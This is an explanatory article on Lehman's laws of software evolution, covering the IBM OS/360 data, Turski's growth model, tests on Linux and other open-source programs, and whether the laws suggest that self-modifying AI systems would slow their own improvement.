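# Lehman's laws of software evolution as an analogy for AI that keeps modifying itself

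## What Lehman's laws say, and the analogy with self-modifying AI

Lehman's laws of software evolution are eight generalisations about how computer programs change over years of use. The computer scientist Meir Lehman studied programming practice inside IBM in 1969 and stated the first three laws in 1974, in his inaugural lecture at Imperial College London. The central idea is that software in use has to keep changing, and that change leaves it more tangled and harder to change again unless someone works on upkeep. Lehman revised the laws several times, last in 1996. Researchers still disagree about how many of them hold. Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*, reviewed forty years of the literature and found that most of the studies confirming or questioning the laws came after the 1996 revision.

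Some writers apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. An AI that keeps rewriting itself resembles a program under constant change, so it should need more and more upkeep, which should slow its improvement. This runs against the older expectation of the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term broadly, both for an AI that improves its own files and for one that builds an entirely new system, even if the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* keeps the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which the company believes no system can do yet. Parts of the process are already under way, though. In May 2026 Anthropic's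 model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its own codebase.

### The eight laws

In plain words, these are the laws as Lehman gave them in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* in 1996, each with the year of its first formulation:

| Law | Name | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I (1974) | Continuing change | People must keep adapting a program in use, or it satisfies them less and less. |
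| II (1974) | Increasing complexity | A program grows more complex as people change it, unless they do work to hold the complexity steady or reduce it. |
| III (1974) | Self-regulation | The process of changing a program regulates itself, so that measurements of it scatter around steady averages. |
| IV (1978) | Conservation of organisational stability | The average rate of effective work on a program stays the same over its lifetime. |
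| V (1978) | Conservation of familiarity | Successive releases contain, on average, about the same amount of change. |
| VI (1991) | Continuing growth | Developers must keep adding functions to keep users satisfied. |
| VII (1996) | Declining quality | Users will see a program's quality fall unless developers rigorously maintain it and adapt it to its changing surroundings. |
| VIII (1996) | Feedback system | The process of changing a program is a set of feedback loops at many levels, and anyone who wants to improve it has to treat it as one. |

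The analogy with AI depends mostly on laws I, II and VII. Law I concerns a mismatch between a program and its surroundings. A payroll program assumes certain tax rules, a certain way of working in the office, and many other things that nobody wrote down. In *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, Lehman and Ramil (2001) call the set of assumptions in such a program infinite, because they count whatever its makers left out as an assumption too. When the tax rules change or users come to want more, some of the assumptions stop being true.

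Law VII describes what users notice when nobody repairs the mismatch. A program can seem worse to its users even if its code hasn't changed, because rival products have appeared and standards have risen. The evidence for this law was thin when Lehman and Ramil wrote, since their data from industrial systems neither supported nor contradicted it.

Under law II, the changes themselves cause the damage. Developers keep adding changes to a structure originally designed for something else, and the dependencies between its parts multiply. Lehman and Ramil point out that the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of parts. Ten modules can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Most of those pairs never interact, but whoever adds the next module has to make sure of that. In the industrial systems they studied, growth tended to follow an inverse-square curve, so a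 system twice the size adds about a quarter as much with each release.

Under laws II and VII, a program's complexity grows and its quality declines unless work is done to prevent it. The analogy with AI often goes wrong because people overlook this condition. A tidy twenty-year-old program does not refute law II if a team has spent those twenty years tidying it. The condition also makes the laws awkward to test, because a researcher who finds stable complexity has to find out how much work went into keeping it stable.

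In his commentary on law II, Lehman made the stronger claim that growth slows as a system ages "whichever strategy is followed", because resources are always limited. A team that neglects upkeep finds every further change more difficult, while a team that does the upkeep has fewer people left for new functions. The argument about AI depends on this stronger claim, which rests on limited resources as much as on complexity.

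The other laws mostly describe the organisation around a program. Critics objected early on that regularities in human behaviour should not be called laws. Lehman answered that the regularities arise from many people and organisations acting together, so a software engineer has to accept them as given, much as a trader accepts supply and demand. For example, he explained law V by the time everyone involved needs to become familiar with the content of a release. This defence makes laws III, IV and V harder to apply to an AI that edits itself with no such organisation around it.

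### Programs that people can finish and programs that they cannot

Lehman at first restricted the laws to "large" programs. He dropped that restriction around 1980, because size alone did not predict how a program would behave, and sorted programs into three types instead.

An S-type program only has to satisfy a fixed, exact specification. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017), a summary of Lehman's 1980 paper, gives the example of the eight queens puzzle, in which eight queens must be placed on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Once a program solves the puzzle correctly, it is finished. A programmer may still make it faster or clearer, as long as the same input gives the same output.

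A P-type program has an exactly stated problem but only an approximate solution. The rules of chess, for example, are exact, and a program could in principle search every possible game. But there are far too many games, so programmers use shortcuts and judge them by how well they work. Lehman later merged this type into the other two.

An E-type program automates a human activity, such as stock trading. Nobody can fully specify it, because its success depends on whether people find the results satisfactory, and people's needs change. The program also changes the activity it serves. Once traders have an automatic system, they trade differently and soon want a different system.

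The laws cover only E-type programs because the pressure to change described in law I comes from the world. An S-type program has a fixed target, so nothing forces anyone to modify it, and without repeated modification law II doesn't apply. The border between the two types is less firm than these definitions suggest. Lehman and Ramil class compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, as S-type, but developers have to change a compiler when its language changes. They also observe that an S-type component takes on E-type characteristics once it runs inside a larger system in the real world.

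### Upkeep, refactoring and rewriting

Lehman called the work that keeps complexity down "anti-regressive", in contrast to the "progressive" work that adds functions. Anti-regressive work includes deleting code that no longer does anything, merging duplicates, restructuring and updating the documentation. The standard example is refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. Users see little or no difference, but later changes take less effort than they otherwise would have, and Lehman and Ramil think that this can decide whether a system survives. They call the question of how much of this work to do "a major paradox", since both too little and too much slow the system's growth. They advise alternating releases that add functions with releases that mainly clean up.

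A rewrite is more drastic because developers abandon the old program and build a replacement from scratch. Law I originally included this option. Herraiz and colleagues show that the 1974 wording had a system undergo change only until replacing or restructuring it became cheaper, and that the 1978 version kept a similar clause. The clause was gone by 1996, but the option still matters for AI. A rewrite discards the old program's accumulated complexity but requires doing the work again. If AI makes that work cheaper, replacement becomes worthwhile sooner, and complexity has less time to build up.

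### What an AI could change about itself

"Self-modification" can mean changing at least three different things. The AI systems in question consist of a language model and the ordinary software around it, called a harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, gives the formula *agent = model + harness*. Coding agents are systems that read, write and run code over many steps with little human help. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires a harness to have four things: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result; tools through which it can affect its surroundings; some management of what enters and leaves the limited text the model can work with at once; and controls that work whether or not the model follows its instructions. An agent can edit all of this, and Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement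 in AI*, regard such editing as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

A model's training code prepares the data, runs the training and measures the result. Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the neural network. An AI could rewrite the training code and produce a successor, or it could start further training that changes its own weights.

Researchers already treat a model's weights and the code around them as separate things to improve. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that improves its harness until the gains level off, then updates the weights. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) models a self-improving system as frozen weights plus changeable code, and argues that the weights plausibly cap what the system can achieve by rewriting its code.

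The harness is E-type software in Lehman's sense. It consists of code and written instructions, serves people whose demands change, and has to keep up with new tools and models.

Training code is ordinary software too, though some of it is close to S-type. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. These results are little evidence for or against Lehman's laws, because the goal and the checks were fixed in advance and nobody had to extend the code afterwards. A company's whole training system is further from S-type, since its hardware, its data and the aims of its researchers keep changing.

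Weights are not software in this sense, because nobody writes them and they have no modules whose connections a programmer could count. Further training changes the weights' values but usually not their number, so the mechanism behind law II has no direct counterpart. Laws I and VII fit somewhat better, because a model with fixed weights becomes increasingly out of date as the world changes. Repeated training may well damage networks in ways specific to them, but settling that requires experiments on networks rather than data about operating systems.

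### The analogy as an argument

Worries of this kind are older than coding agents. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, listed two among many possible obstacles to self-improvement. Errors too mild to hurt performance are hard to find, so they could pile up from one generation to the next until the system fails. And a system that can analyse itself completely at the start might lose that ability as it grows more complex. The economist Robin Hanson has a version closer to Lehman's, under the name of software rot. Put as premises, the argument runs:

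1. A self-modifying AI is an E-type system.
2. Each change that it makes to itself adds complexity.
3. Upkeep therefore takes a growing share of its effort.

Conclusion: its self-improvement slows.

Each premise can fail separately, and the cases in the sections that follow test them.

Premise 1 depends on what the AI is improving and who judges the result. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the criteria or the way it improves. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey concern the bounded kind. An agent that only has to raise its score on a fixed test is closer to S-type than E-type, regardless of what its designers hope to use it for later.

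Two papers give AI-specific arguments for premise 2. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) extends Lehman's idea to coding agents and finds a somewhat different cause of decay: agents work very fast while seeing only part of the system, and the effects compound across runs. *Loosely-Structured Software* (2026) adds that when a system of agents modifies itself, a patch can help with the current task but make the whole system worse. However, a change can also delete code, and an agent can refactor in the same edit that adds a function. A successor with a new harness and freshly trained weights need not inherit any of the old patches.

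Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2 alone. Maintenance can get easier even as complexity rises, if the AI gets better at understanding tangled code faster than the code becomes tangled. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. This is one engineer's estimate about the company's own product, but it suggests that the effort needed for maintenance can fall steeply.

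Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also depends on Lehman's assumption that resources are limited. Suppose that upkeep rises from 20% of an AI's effort to 60%. If total effort stays at 100 units, the effort left for improvement falls from 80 units to 40. If the total triples to 300 units, 120 units are left for improvement, more than before. A self-improving AI's capacity for work might grow in this way, whereas Lehman had in mind programming teams of limited size and budget.

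Improvement can also slow without any maintenance burden. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that optimises other programs for speed and is then run on its own code. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more, because nothing is left to find. A harness with frozen weights could level off for a similar reason, if the ceiling proposed in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* exists. A flattening curve of test scores is therefore weak evidence for the analogy. Stronger evidence would be measurements showing that later changes take more work than earlier changes of the same size.

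## IBM's OS/360, the system the laws came from

OS/360 was the operating system of IBM's System/360 mainframes, at a time when IBM dominated the computer industry. Lehman and his colleague Laszlo Belady obtained the company's records of how the system had changed since its first release. They set out the first three laws, and the figures behind them, in *A model of large program development* (Belady and Lehman, 1976). They treated the program and the people changing it as a single system and looked for patterns in its overall figures, without studying the code itself.

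### What they measured

For each release, the records listed the size of the system, the number of modules that programmers had added, deleted or changed, the release date, and the labour and machine time it took. A module was a part of the program that had its own function and that the machine stored as a unit. Belady and Lehman numbered the releases in sequence. They left out the first, because no outside user had yet reported faults in it, and another that was outside the main line of development. That left 21 sets of observations.

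From one release to the next the figures jumped about, but the long-term trends were smooth. With M for the number of modules and R for the release number, size followed a straight line:

M = 760 + 200R

So a typical release added 200 modules, early or late. Complexity was harder, since nobody had an agreed way of measuring it. They settled for the fraction of the system's modules that programmers handled in the course of a release. The reasoning was that in a well-structured program a change stays in one place, so a rising fraction suggests that changes are spreading. Their fitted curve for this fraction, C, was:

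C = 0.14 + 0.0012R²

The formula gives 0.17 at release 5 and 0.62 at release 20. Combined with the size equation, this means programmers handled about 300 of 1,760 modules for release 5 and about 2,950 of 4,760 for release 20. Net growth was 200 modules each time, but release 20 required programmers to handle ten times as many modules. This is the strongest evidence for law II from OS/360. An exponential curve also fitted the data, but Belady and Lehman chose the quadratic because it was simpler. Neither curve could have held for much longer, as the quadratic reaches 1 at about release 27, when programmers would have to handle every module in the system.

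Programmers handled about eleven modules a day throughout the life of the system, whatever changes IBM made to its methods, tools and staffing. Belady and Lehman's *The Characteristics of Large Systems* reports similarly steady rates of about six modules a day for DOS, a smaller IBM operating system, and about eight for a military stock control system. At eleven a day, the 300 modules of release 5 take about 27 days and the 2,950 of release 20 take about 270. Releases of OS/360 therefore took longer and longer, although the system grew by equal steps.

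Better tools made no visible difference here, which casts doubt on the expectation that they will keep ahead of the maintenance burden. But Belady and Lehman attributed the constant rate to feedback loops in the organisation, which an AI editing its own code might lack.

They also noticed that releases where the work had gone faster had a higher fraction of modules handled. Their second equation for complexity adds 0.008 for every extra module handled per day, so doubling the pace from 11 to 22 would bring another 9% of the system into the release. They took this as a sign that hurried teams make more errors and then patch the symptoms instead of finding the cause, and people who had worked on the project agreed. The statistical evidence is weaker than this explanation suggests, because both quantities come from the same count of handled modules. The two authors admit that some correlation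 is therefore to be expected.

### The ceiling of 400 modules

Net growth varied considerably around the average of 200 modules, but it went far above 400 only three times. The first of these releases was so poor that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release. The second and third brought serious delays and disappointing performance. After the third, release 20, the system split into at least two systems, which nobody had planned. Lehman and Ramil name the successors as VS/1 and VS/2 in *Evolution in Software and Related Areas*.

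Belady and Lehman's explanation for the ceiling does not depend on anything peculiar to IBM. Tests find only the faults that their designers thought to look for. Users then run the release in ways that no test designer imagined, and more faults appear. These faults are fairly easy to separate if developers made only a few changes since the previous release, but after very many changes the faults interact, and untangling them takes disproportionately more work. An AI that made large batches of changes to itself between outside checks could run into the same difficulty.

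The ceiling stayed at about 400 modules for almost a decade, although the system grew several times over. At release 2, 400 modules would have been a third of the system, and at release 20 only about a twelfth. Belady and Lehman concluded that the limit was a property of the program and the organisation together, but they had only three cases and chose the figure of 400 after seeing the data. The break-up may instead have happened because IBM was introducing its new System/370 machines, with VS/1 and VS/2 as their operating systems.

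The ceiling was part of a larger pattern in which Belady and Lehman saw growth ripple around a straight line. They read the ripple as a sign that the system regulated itself through feedback. Users and managers press for new functions, so the program grows faster. Faster growth makes the design, coding and testing worse and leaves the documentation further behind. Eventually the team has to spend a release mostly on corrections and restructuring, and the program barely grows or even shrinks. Users and managers then press for new functions again. On this account, growth in release 20 outran the forces that normally checked it.

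The regularity was striking because no manager had aimed for a straight line. But random variation can also produce a ripple around a trend. In *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997) found a similar ripple in another system and conceded that it could be noise, the sum of many short-term decisions.

### Models of the maintenance burden

Equations fitted to past releases describe a trend without explaining it, so Belady and Lehman also built models of what might produce it. One divides a fixed budget into three parts: progressive work on new functions and repairs, anti-regressive work on upkeep, and the extra cost of complexity left by earlier neglect. If every four units of progressive work need one unit of upkeep to keep complexity level, a manager with 100 units can spend 80 on progress and 20 on upkeep indefinitely. Spending all 100 on progress looks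 better at first, but the skipped upkeep accumulates and takes a growing part of later budgets. When Belady and Lehman simulated managers who neglected upkeep until progress fell sharply, then cut it again once things improved, the model produced cycles like those in the OS/360 data, though the cost of complexity still rose over the long run.

Another model puts a limit on size. It assumes that a larger program generates more errors and that the team has a fixed number of hours, h. Let each error take r hours to repair, each hour of work introduce f new errors, and each module give rise to d errors per period. Growth stops when repairs use up all the hours, which happens at a size of

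h(1 − rf) / rd

The program approaches this size more and more slowly and never passes it. The limit is proportional to h, so a team twice as large can sustain a program twice as large. If the team later shrinks, the program may exceed the new limit, and errors then accumulate. For an AI whose capacity for work keeps growing, the limit would keep rising.

C. M. Woodside's 1980 model was based on the balance between progressive and anti-regressive work, as were some later simulations. Herraiz and colleagues call it the first mathematical model of software evolution. They also list it among the early validations of the laws, but this overstates what it established. A model that starts from the ideas behind the laws can show that they are consistent with each other and could produce the observed curves, but not that real programs behave that way.

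The same caution applies to a claim that matters more for the argument about AI. In *The Characteristics of Large Systems*, Belady and Lehman say that structural upkeep will probably take an ever-increasing share of maintenance resources, until maintenance is no longer worthwhile and a rewrite becomes inevitable. The AI argument has almost exactly the same premise, that upkeep takes a growing share of a self-modifying AI's effort. Belady and Lehman based their claim on their models of the programming process and had no records showing how IBM's programmers divided their time between upkeep and new functions.

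### Turski's growth model and the FEAST project

Twenty years later Lehman returned to the subject with FEAST (Feedback, Evolution And Software Technology), a project that began in 1996 and used data from British industry and the Ministry of Defence. Lehman and his colleagues first examined FW, a financial transaction system from the company Logica, installed at about a hundred sites. They selected 21 releases, over which FW grew from 977 modules to 2,699.

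Władysław Turski, a member of the group, proposed the inverse-square curve of growth, which needs only one constant. If S is the size of one release, the next release adds

E / S²

modules, where E stands for the effort that goes into a release. The square reflects the idea that the complexity a programmer has to cope with rises much faster than size does. In Turski (2002), in *The reference model for smooth growth of software systems revisited*, the step from release to release becomes continuous growth, which makes the consequence easy to derive. The rate of growth is

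dS/dt = E / S²

Multiplying both sides by S² and integrating, with E constant and a starting size of S₀, gives

S³ = S₀³ + 3Et

Once the starting size no longer matters much, S grows with the cube root of time. A program that reaches a certain size after one year reaches twice that size after eight. This result assumes constant effort. For steady growth, E has to rise with the square of the program's size. If E rises faster than that, growth accelerates even though each module is harder to add than the last.

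The evidence from FW for this curve is mixed. In its favour, Turski could estimate E from the first six releases alone and get about as good a fit to all 21 as with the full data, with an average error of about 75 modules. A straight line needed more releases before it settled down. With all the data in hand, however, the line fitted about as well as the curve. Lehman and colleagues preferred the curve partly because no system can grow forever, which is an argument from common sense and not from the data. (Turski's curve never stops growing either. It only slows down.)

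The published sizes also pose a problem for the inverse-square rule, which predicts that a release starting from 2,315 modules should add less than a fifth of what a release starting from 977 adds. FW's second release in the sequence added 367 modules to 977, and its twentieth added 381 to 2,315, the largest increase of all. Growth did slow on average, from about 102 modules per release in the first nine steps to about 73 in the last eleven, but the slowdown is mild, and a single large release is enough to make it less clear. Lehman and colleagues noted that the last two points appeared to be outliers and declined to interpret them.

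Herraiz and colleagues report that the 1997 study supported all of the laws except V and VII. Lehman's group was more cautious in its own summary, where it also put a question mark against law III. It counted law II as supported, but only because the inverse-square curve fits. The study measured neither complexity nor effort. If Logica had gradually moved programmers to other projects, FW's growth could have slowed in the same way without any increase in complexity.

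FEAST then collected data from six systems, including two real-time systems and the kernel of an operating system. Lehman and Ramil set aside one, a defence system still in its initial development. In the other five, growth per release mostly declined, and Lehman and Ramil judged the data broadly consistent with seven of the eight laws. Herraiz and colleagues report that the project could not confirm the remaining one, law II, for lack of data. The decline was not fixed, since four of the five systems began to grow faster again in mid-life. Lehman and Ramil suggest that something had changed in the program, the process or the surroundings, and they fitted separate curves before and after the break.

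An earlier study outside Lehman's group, Shamim Pirzada's 1988 doctoral thesis, compared three lines of the operating system UNIX. Only the commercially supported line's growth slowed as the laws predict. The research line grew rapidly, and the academic line's growth accelerated. According to Herraiz and colleagues, Pirzada's explanation was that commercial pressure constrains growth and encourages structural decay.

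### How far the evidence can be tested

The most obvious weakness is the small amount of data. In *Three books discuss three small data sets* (Shape of Code, 2019), the software researcher Derek Jones counts only 19 releases in the OS/360 data, finds values that differ from one published graph to another, and complains that the same few points reappear under new captions. Belady and Lehman themselves warned that 21 observations called for extreme care, and that nearly all their data came from one large organisation. When they began to look further, they found similar trends in a smaller IBM operating system and a program written outside the company. This evidence made the laws worth testing on other software but hardly established them.

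The measure of complexity is a more serious problem. Belady and Lehman called it "clearly inadequate" because it does not separate the structure of the system from the kind of work that people chose to do on it. If managers put twice as many changes into each release, the fraction of modules handled goes up even if the code is no more tangled. The constant work rate makes this worse. If programmers handle eleven modules a day, the fraction handled in a release is eleven times the release's length in days, divided by the number of modules in the system. A rising fraction then means only that the time between releases grew faster than the program did, which could result from tangled code or from a decision to release less often. The steady net growth of 200 modules is some evidence for tangled code, but net growth leaves out improvements that programmers made inside existing modules.

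Lawrence's *An Examination of Evolution Dynamics* (1982) was the first independent statistical test of the laws, of which there were then five. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (2011), report that the study covered nine projects over three to nine years, including four operating systems and three batch-processing systems, and used measures such as modules changed per release and requests for modification. They say Lawrence found little support for any law except the first, while Herraiz and colleagues record laws I and II as confirmed and the other three as not. Both groups agree that the regularities of growth and work rate seen in OS/360 did not carry over. Lawrence thought part of the trouble was that nobody had defined "complexity" or "changes" precisely enough to test.

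Even with better definitions, laws II and VII would be hard to refute because both contain the word "unless". A program that grows more complex confirms law II, but if it doesn't, a defender can say that somebody must have done the upkeep. Growth curves can be explained in the same way. Slowing growth counts as a sign of complexity, while Lehman and Ramil hold that enough anti-regressive work can keep growth close to a straight line. When other researchers found that Linux was growing at an accelerating rate, Lehman's group called it an anomaly.

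Shape of Code concludes that Lehman's laws have survived because they are too vague to prove wrong, and that they make no predictions. The claim about predictions is a little unfair to the original work, because Belady and Lehman used the lengthening intervals between OS/360 releases to forecast later ones, with great success by their own account. But they made those forecasts from curves fitted to one system, which anyone could have done without believing in a law. The claim about vagueness has good support. Neamtiu and colleagues tested all eight laws on nine open-source programs and found that only laws I and VI held for every program. Each of the other six either failed for some programs or came out true or false depending on the definition chosen.

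Law II can in principle be refuted if someone records upkeep separately from other work. A program that stayed easy to change through years of additions, even though its developers did almost no upkeep, would count against it. Even the weaker finding that upkeep is necessary but takes a small and steady share of the effort would cast doubt on the argument about AI. The OS/360 records cannot settle either point because they do not show how much of the work was upkeep.

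Lehman defended the word "law" on the grounds that engineers have to accept these regularities as given, but that does not help here. In the 1997 paper, Lehman and colleagues add that overcoming them takes expertise in management, sociology and organisational dynamics. This is a reasonable defence of the steady work rate and the ceiling on growth, which may well have come from the way IBM worked, but it also implies that a different organisation could escape them. Law II is supposed to hold because of the structure of the program itself, and the only OS/360 evidence for that is a single indirect measure.

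## The Linux kernel and other open-source tests of the laws

Belady and Lehman had to work from the summary figures that IBM kept for each release of OS/360. Anyone can download the published versions of an open-source program and measure the code itself, so many later tests of the laws have used such programs. They have especially used the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that Linus Torvalds announced in 1991. Until 2003 its developers maintained two lines of the kernel. New features went into a development line, which often had a new release every few days, while a stable line for ordinary users received mostly fixes.

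### Growth that did not slow down

In 2000, Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, measured 96 releases of the kernel. They expected its growth to slow, as the laws predict, partly because volunteers often prefer writing new code to testing and restructuring old code. They found instead that growth was speeding up. With X for the number of days since version 1.0 in March 1994, and Y for the number of lines without comments and blanks, the development releases followed the curve

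Y = 0.21X² + 252X + 90,055

The fit was very close, with an R² of 0.997, where 1 would be perfect. According to this formula, the kernel grew by about 250 lines a day at first and by nearly 1,100 a day after 2,000 days.

Robles, Amor and colleagues (2005), in *Evolution and Growth in Large Libre Software Projects*, repeated Godfrey and Tu's analysis with 580 releases, up to December 2004, when the kernel had 4.1 million lines. They again found accelerating growth. They concluded that the acceleration had become stronger because the coefficient of the squared term was 0.26 in their curve, up from 0.21 in the earlier one. This conclusion goes too far, since the other terms of the two curves also differ. Godfrey and Tu's curve, extended to December 2004, gives about 4.3 million lines, so the kernel had grown roughly as predicted.

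*The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* (Israeli and Feitelson, 2010), the most detailed study, examined 810 releases from March 1994 to August 2008. Growth accelerated up to version 2.5 and was closer to linear in version 2.6, which began in December 2003. Israeli and Feitelson judged this by eye because they thought statistical tests would depend too much on the choice of test. As Herraiz and colleagues point out, the change came when the developers merged their two lines of development into one, so it may reflect the new release policy. Even linear growth is faster than the steadily slowing growth Lehman expected, and Israeli and Feitelson saw no evidence that complexity was limiting the kernel's growth.

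When Lehman and his colleagues called the Linux result an anomaly in 2001, they objected to how Godfrey and Tu had measured growth. Lehman counted modules and plotted them against release numbers, whereas Godfrey and Tu counted lines of code and plotted them against time. Lehman thought line counts depended too much on each programmer's taste and habits. That worry is reasonable in general, but Godfrey and Tu had also counted source files, which grew in much the same way. Release numbers would have worked badly for Linux because it had two parallel release series, and combining them into one sequence makes the kernel appear to shrink when the sequence switches from one to the other. Herraiz and colleagues add that neither the laws nor Lehman's other publications specify which measures a test should use.

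### Average and total complexity

A program's growth rate is only indirect evidence of its complexity. Israeli and Feitelson also measured complexity directly, using McCabe's cyclomatic complexity. They calculated this score for each function, a named block of code that does a particular job, by counting its conditional branches and adding one. A function with three "if" statements therefore scores 4. Critics object that the score mostly tracks the number of lines and ignores how data moves through a program, but no other measure is more widely accepted.

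The kernel's total score rose as it grew, while the average per function fell. The median function scored 4 in 1994 and 2 from 2003 onwards. The share of functions scoring above 10, a common warning level, fell from 15% to about 8%. But the number of functions scoring 50 or more rose from 15 in version 1.0 to about 400 in version 2.6.

The average fell mainly because developers added many small functions, though they also reworked some of the worst old ones. One function had grown into a long list of cases with a score of almost 600, which dropped to 6 when developers replaced the list with a lookup table. Part of that drop occurred because the score counts cases but not table entries. Israeli and Feitelson still consider the change a real improvement, because a table is easier to understand and maintain.

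A program's average complexity can fall while its total complexity rises. Suppose a program has 100 functions with an average complexity score of 6, for a total of 600. Over several years, patches raise the average for these functions to 8, and developers add 300 new functions that score 2 each. The total is now 800 + 600 = 1,400, more than twice what it was, but the average over all 400 functions has fallen to 3.5. The program looks simpler on average even though its old functions have become harder to work on.

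The average is a better guide than the total to how hard a change will be, because the total mostly reflects size, and a developer seldom has to understand more than the code near the change. But a plain average gives a function that nobody touches as much weight as one that developers change every week. If 80% of the changes in the example are to the old functions, the average score weighted by changes is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, up from 6. This weighting could matter a lot, since Neamtiu and colleagues found that most changes to the programs they studied were to a small part of the code. Israeli and Feitelson's averages treat all functions alike, so they cannot show whether changes to the kernel became easier or harder.

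The same problem affects their evidence on law VII, about declining quality. They used a maintainability index, in which a higher value means code that should be easier to maintain:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23C − 16.2 ln(L) + 50 sin(√(2.46p))

Here V is the average volume of a function, calculated from the symbols in its code, C is its average McCabe score, L is its average number of lines, and p is the share of lines that are comments. The kernel's index rose over the fourteen years. But halving the average length of a function adds about 11 points through L alone, so developers can raise the index by adding many short functions. The index is also hardly independent of the finding about complexity. Israeli and Feitelson also mention the growing use of Linux as a sign of quality, though people may choose a free operating system for other reasons.

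Herraiz and colleagues list laws II and VII as contradicted by this study, but Israeli and Feitelson called both laws practically impossible to prove or disprove because each contains an "unless". They concluded that the preventive maintenance they saw in the kernel seems to support the laws. They also doubted that anyone can realistically separate work that extends a system from work that keeps it maintainable. If they are right, it will be hard to test law II by recording upkeep separately.

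### Tests on other programs

Linux's accelerating growth turned out to be unusual. Robles and colleagues also examined three kernels from the BSD family, another branch of open-source operating systems, and found roughly linear growth, although one had accelerated until 2000. Among 18 other large programs, 16 grew linearly or nearly so. The slowing growth that Lehman's group had found in industry was therefore also unusual among these programs.

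Pirzada's 1988 comparison of UNIX versions had already suggested that the type of organisation matters, because only the commercial line slowed down. But the comparison covered nine research versions from 1971 to 1987, while the commercial versions all came from 1983 to 1986, a short period for detecting a trend. Pirzada proposed restricting law III to commercial software, and Lehman rejected the proposal.

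Stefan Koch's study, published in 2005 and 2007, was by far the largest. Koch fitted growth curves to 8,621 projects on the hosting site SourceForge. Most grew in a straight line or slowed down, but about 40% accelerated, and these tended to be large projects with many contributors. Herraiz and colleagues argue that the majority's apparent support for Lehman is misleading. About two thirds of the projects had a single developer, and SourceForge contains many abandoned projects. When developers stop working on a project, its growth curve flattens just as it would if complexity were slowing them down.

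Neamtiu and colleagues studied fewer programs in more depth. Their nine programs, which included the Bash command shell, the SQLite database and the Samba file server, had 705 releases and a combined 108 years of history. Their measures of complexity included McCabe scores and common coupling, which occurs when modules depend on the same shared variables. The total McCabe score and total coupling rose in all nine programs. After adjustment for size, the McCabe score rose in three programs and coupling in only one.

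Neamtiu and colleagues divided coupling by the number of possible pairs of modules, which is questionable because that number grows much faster than the program does. Ten modules with 20 links between them use 44% of the 45 possible pairs. A hundred modules with 200 links use only 4% of the 4,950 possible pairs, although each module still has four links on average. The adjusted figure can therefore fall even when the modules are just as entangled as before.

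Other results from this study give Lehman's laws more support. Growth slowed in seven of the nine programs, and in three of them size rose roughly with the cube root of time, as in Turski's model. This does not prove that complexity was the cause, because a mature program may also grow slowly when its users want little more from it. In related work, the same group found that programmers rarely set out to reduce complexity. When a release did reduce it, the reduction was usually a by-product of a large redesign. For example, the developers of BIND, a server that looks up internet addresses, rewrote two of its components, and the program shrank from 254,000 lines to 206,000. Its growth had been slowing slightly before the rewrite and accelerated afterwards. This is a single case, but it fits the idea that replacing old code makes further growth easier.

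On law VII, Neamtiu and colleagues found no significant rise in the number of known defects in any of the nine programs, and defects per line fell in all of them. However, defect counts are a poor measure of quality because they depend on how many people use a program and report its faults. In a 2008 review of open-source studies, Juan Fernández-Ramil and colleagues considered the law possibly confirmed because the number of defects tended to grow.

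Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues (2013), in *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project*, examined the record of individual changes to glibc, a library of basic functions that most Linux programs need, from 1991 to 2011. They concluded that some of the laws may not hold for it. It was unclear whether the laws apply to glibc, because it mostly implements published standards and so resembles a program with a fixed specification. They classed it as E-type, the kind of program the laws cover, because the standards and the supported hardware kept changing. In 1992 the Linux developers, unhappy with glibc's direction, began maintaining their own version, and most Linux systems returned to the original only after it had adapted to their needs.

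Herraiz and colleagues also record two studies with conflicting results. Bauer and Pizka (2003) reviewed eight projects without measuring them and confirmed every law. Vasa (2010) measured 40 systems and found evidence against laws II and VII. The table follows Herraiz and colleagues' classification except in the entries marked "unclear", where the evidence is more mixed than they suggest.

| Study | I: continuing change | II: increasing complexity | VI: continuing growth | VII: declining quality |
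|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirzada (1988) | Supported | Unclear | Not tested | Not tested |
| Godfrey and Tu (2000) | Supported | Contradicted | Supported | Not tested |
| Bauer and Pizka (2003) | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Robles and colleagues (2005) | Supported | Contradicted | Supported | Not tested |
| Koch (2005, 2007) | Supported | Unclear | Supported | Not tested |
| Israeli and Feitelson (2010) | Supported | Unclear | Supported | Unclear |
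| Vasa (2010) | Supported | Contradicted | Supported | Contradicted |
| Neamtiu and colleagues (2011) | Supported | Unclear | Supported | Contradicted |

Every study that tested laws I and VI, on continuing change and growth, supported them. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because researchers mostly chose programs that people were still developing. Testing law I's claim that users grow dissatisfied with a program that isn't adapted requires studying neglected programs. One example of such dissatisfaction is that the Linux developers temporarily left glibc.

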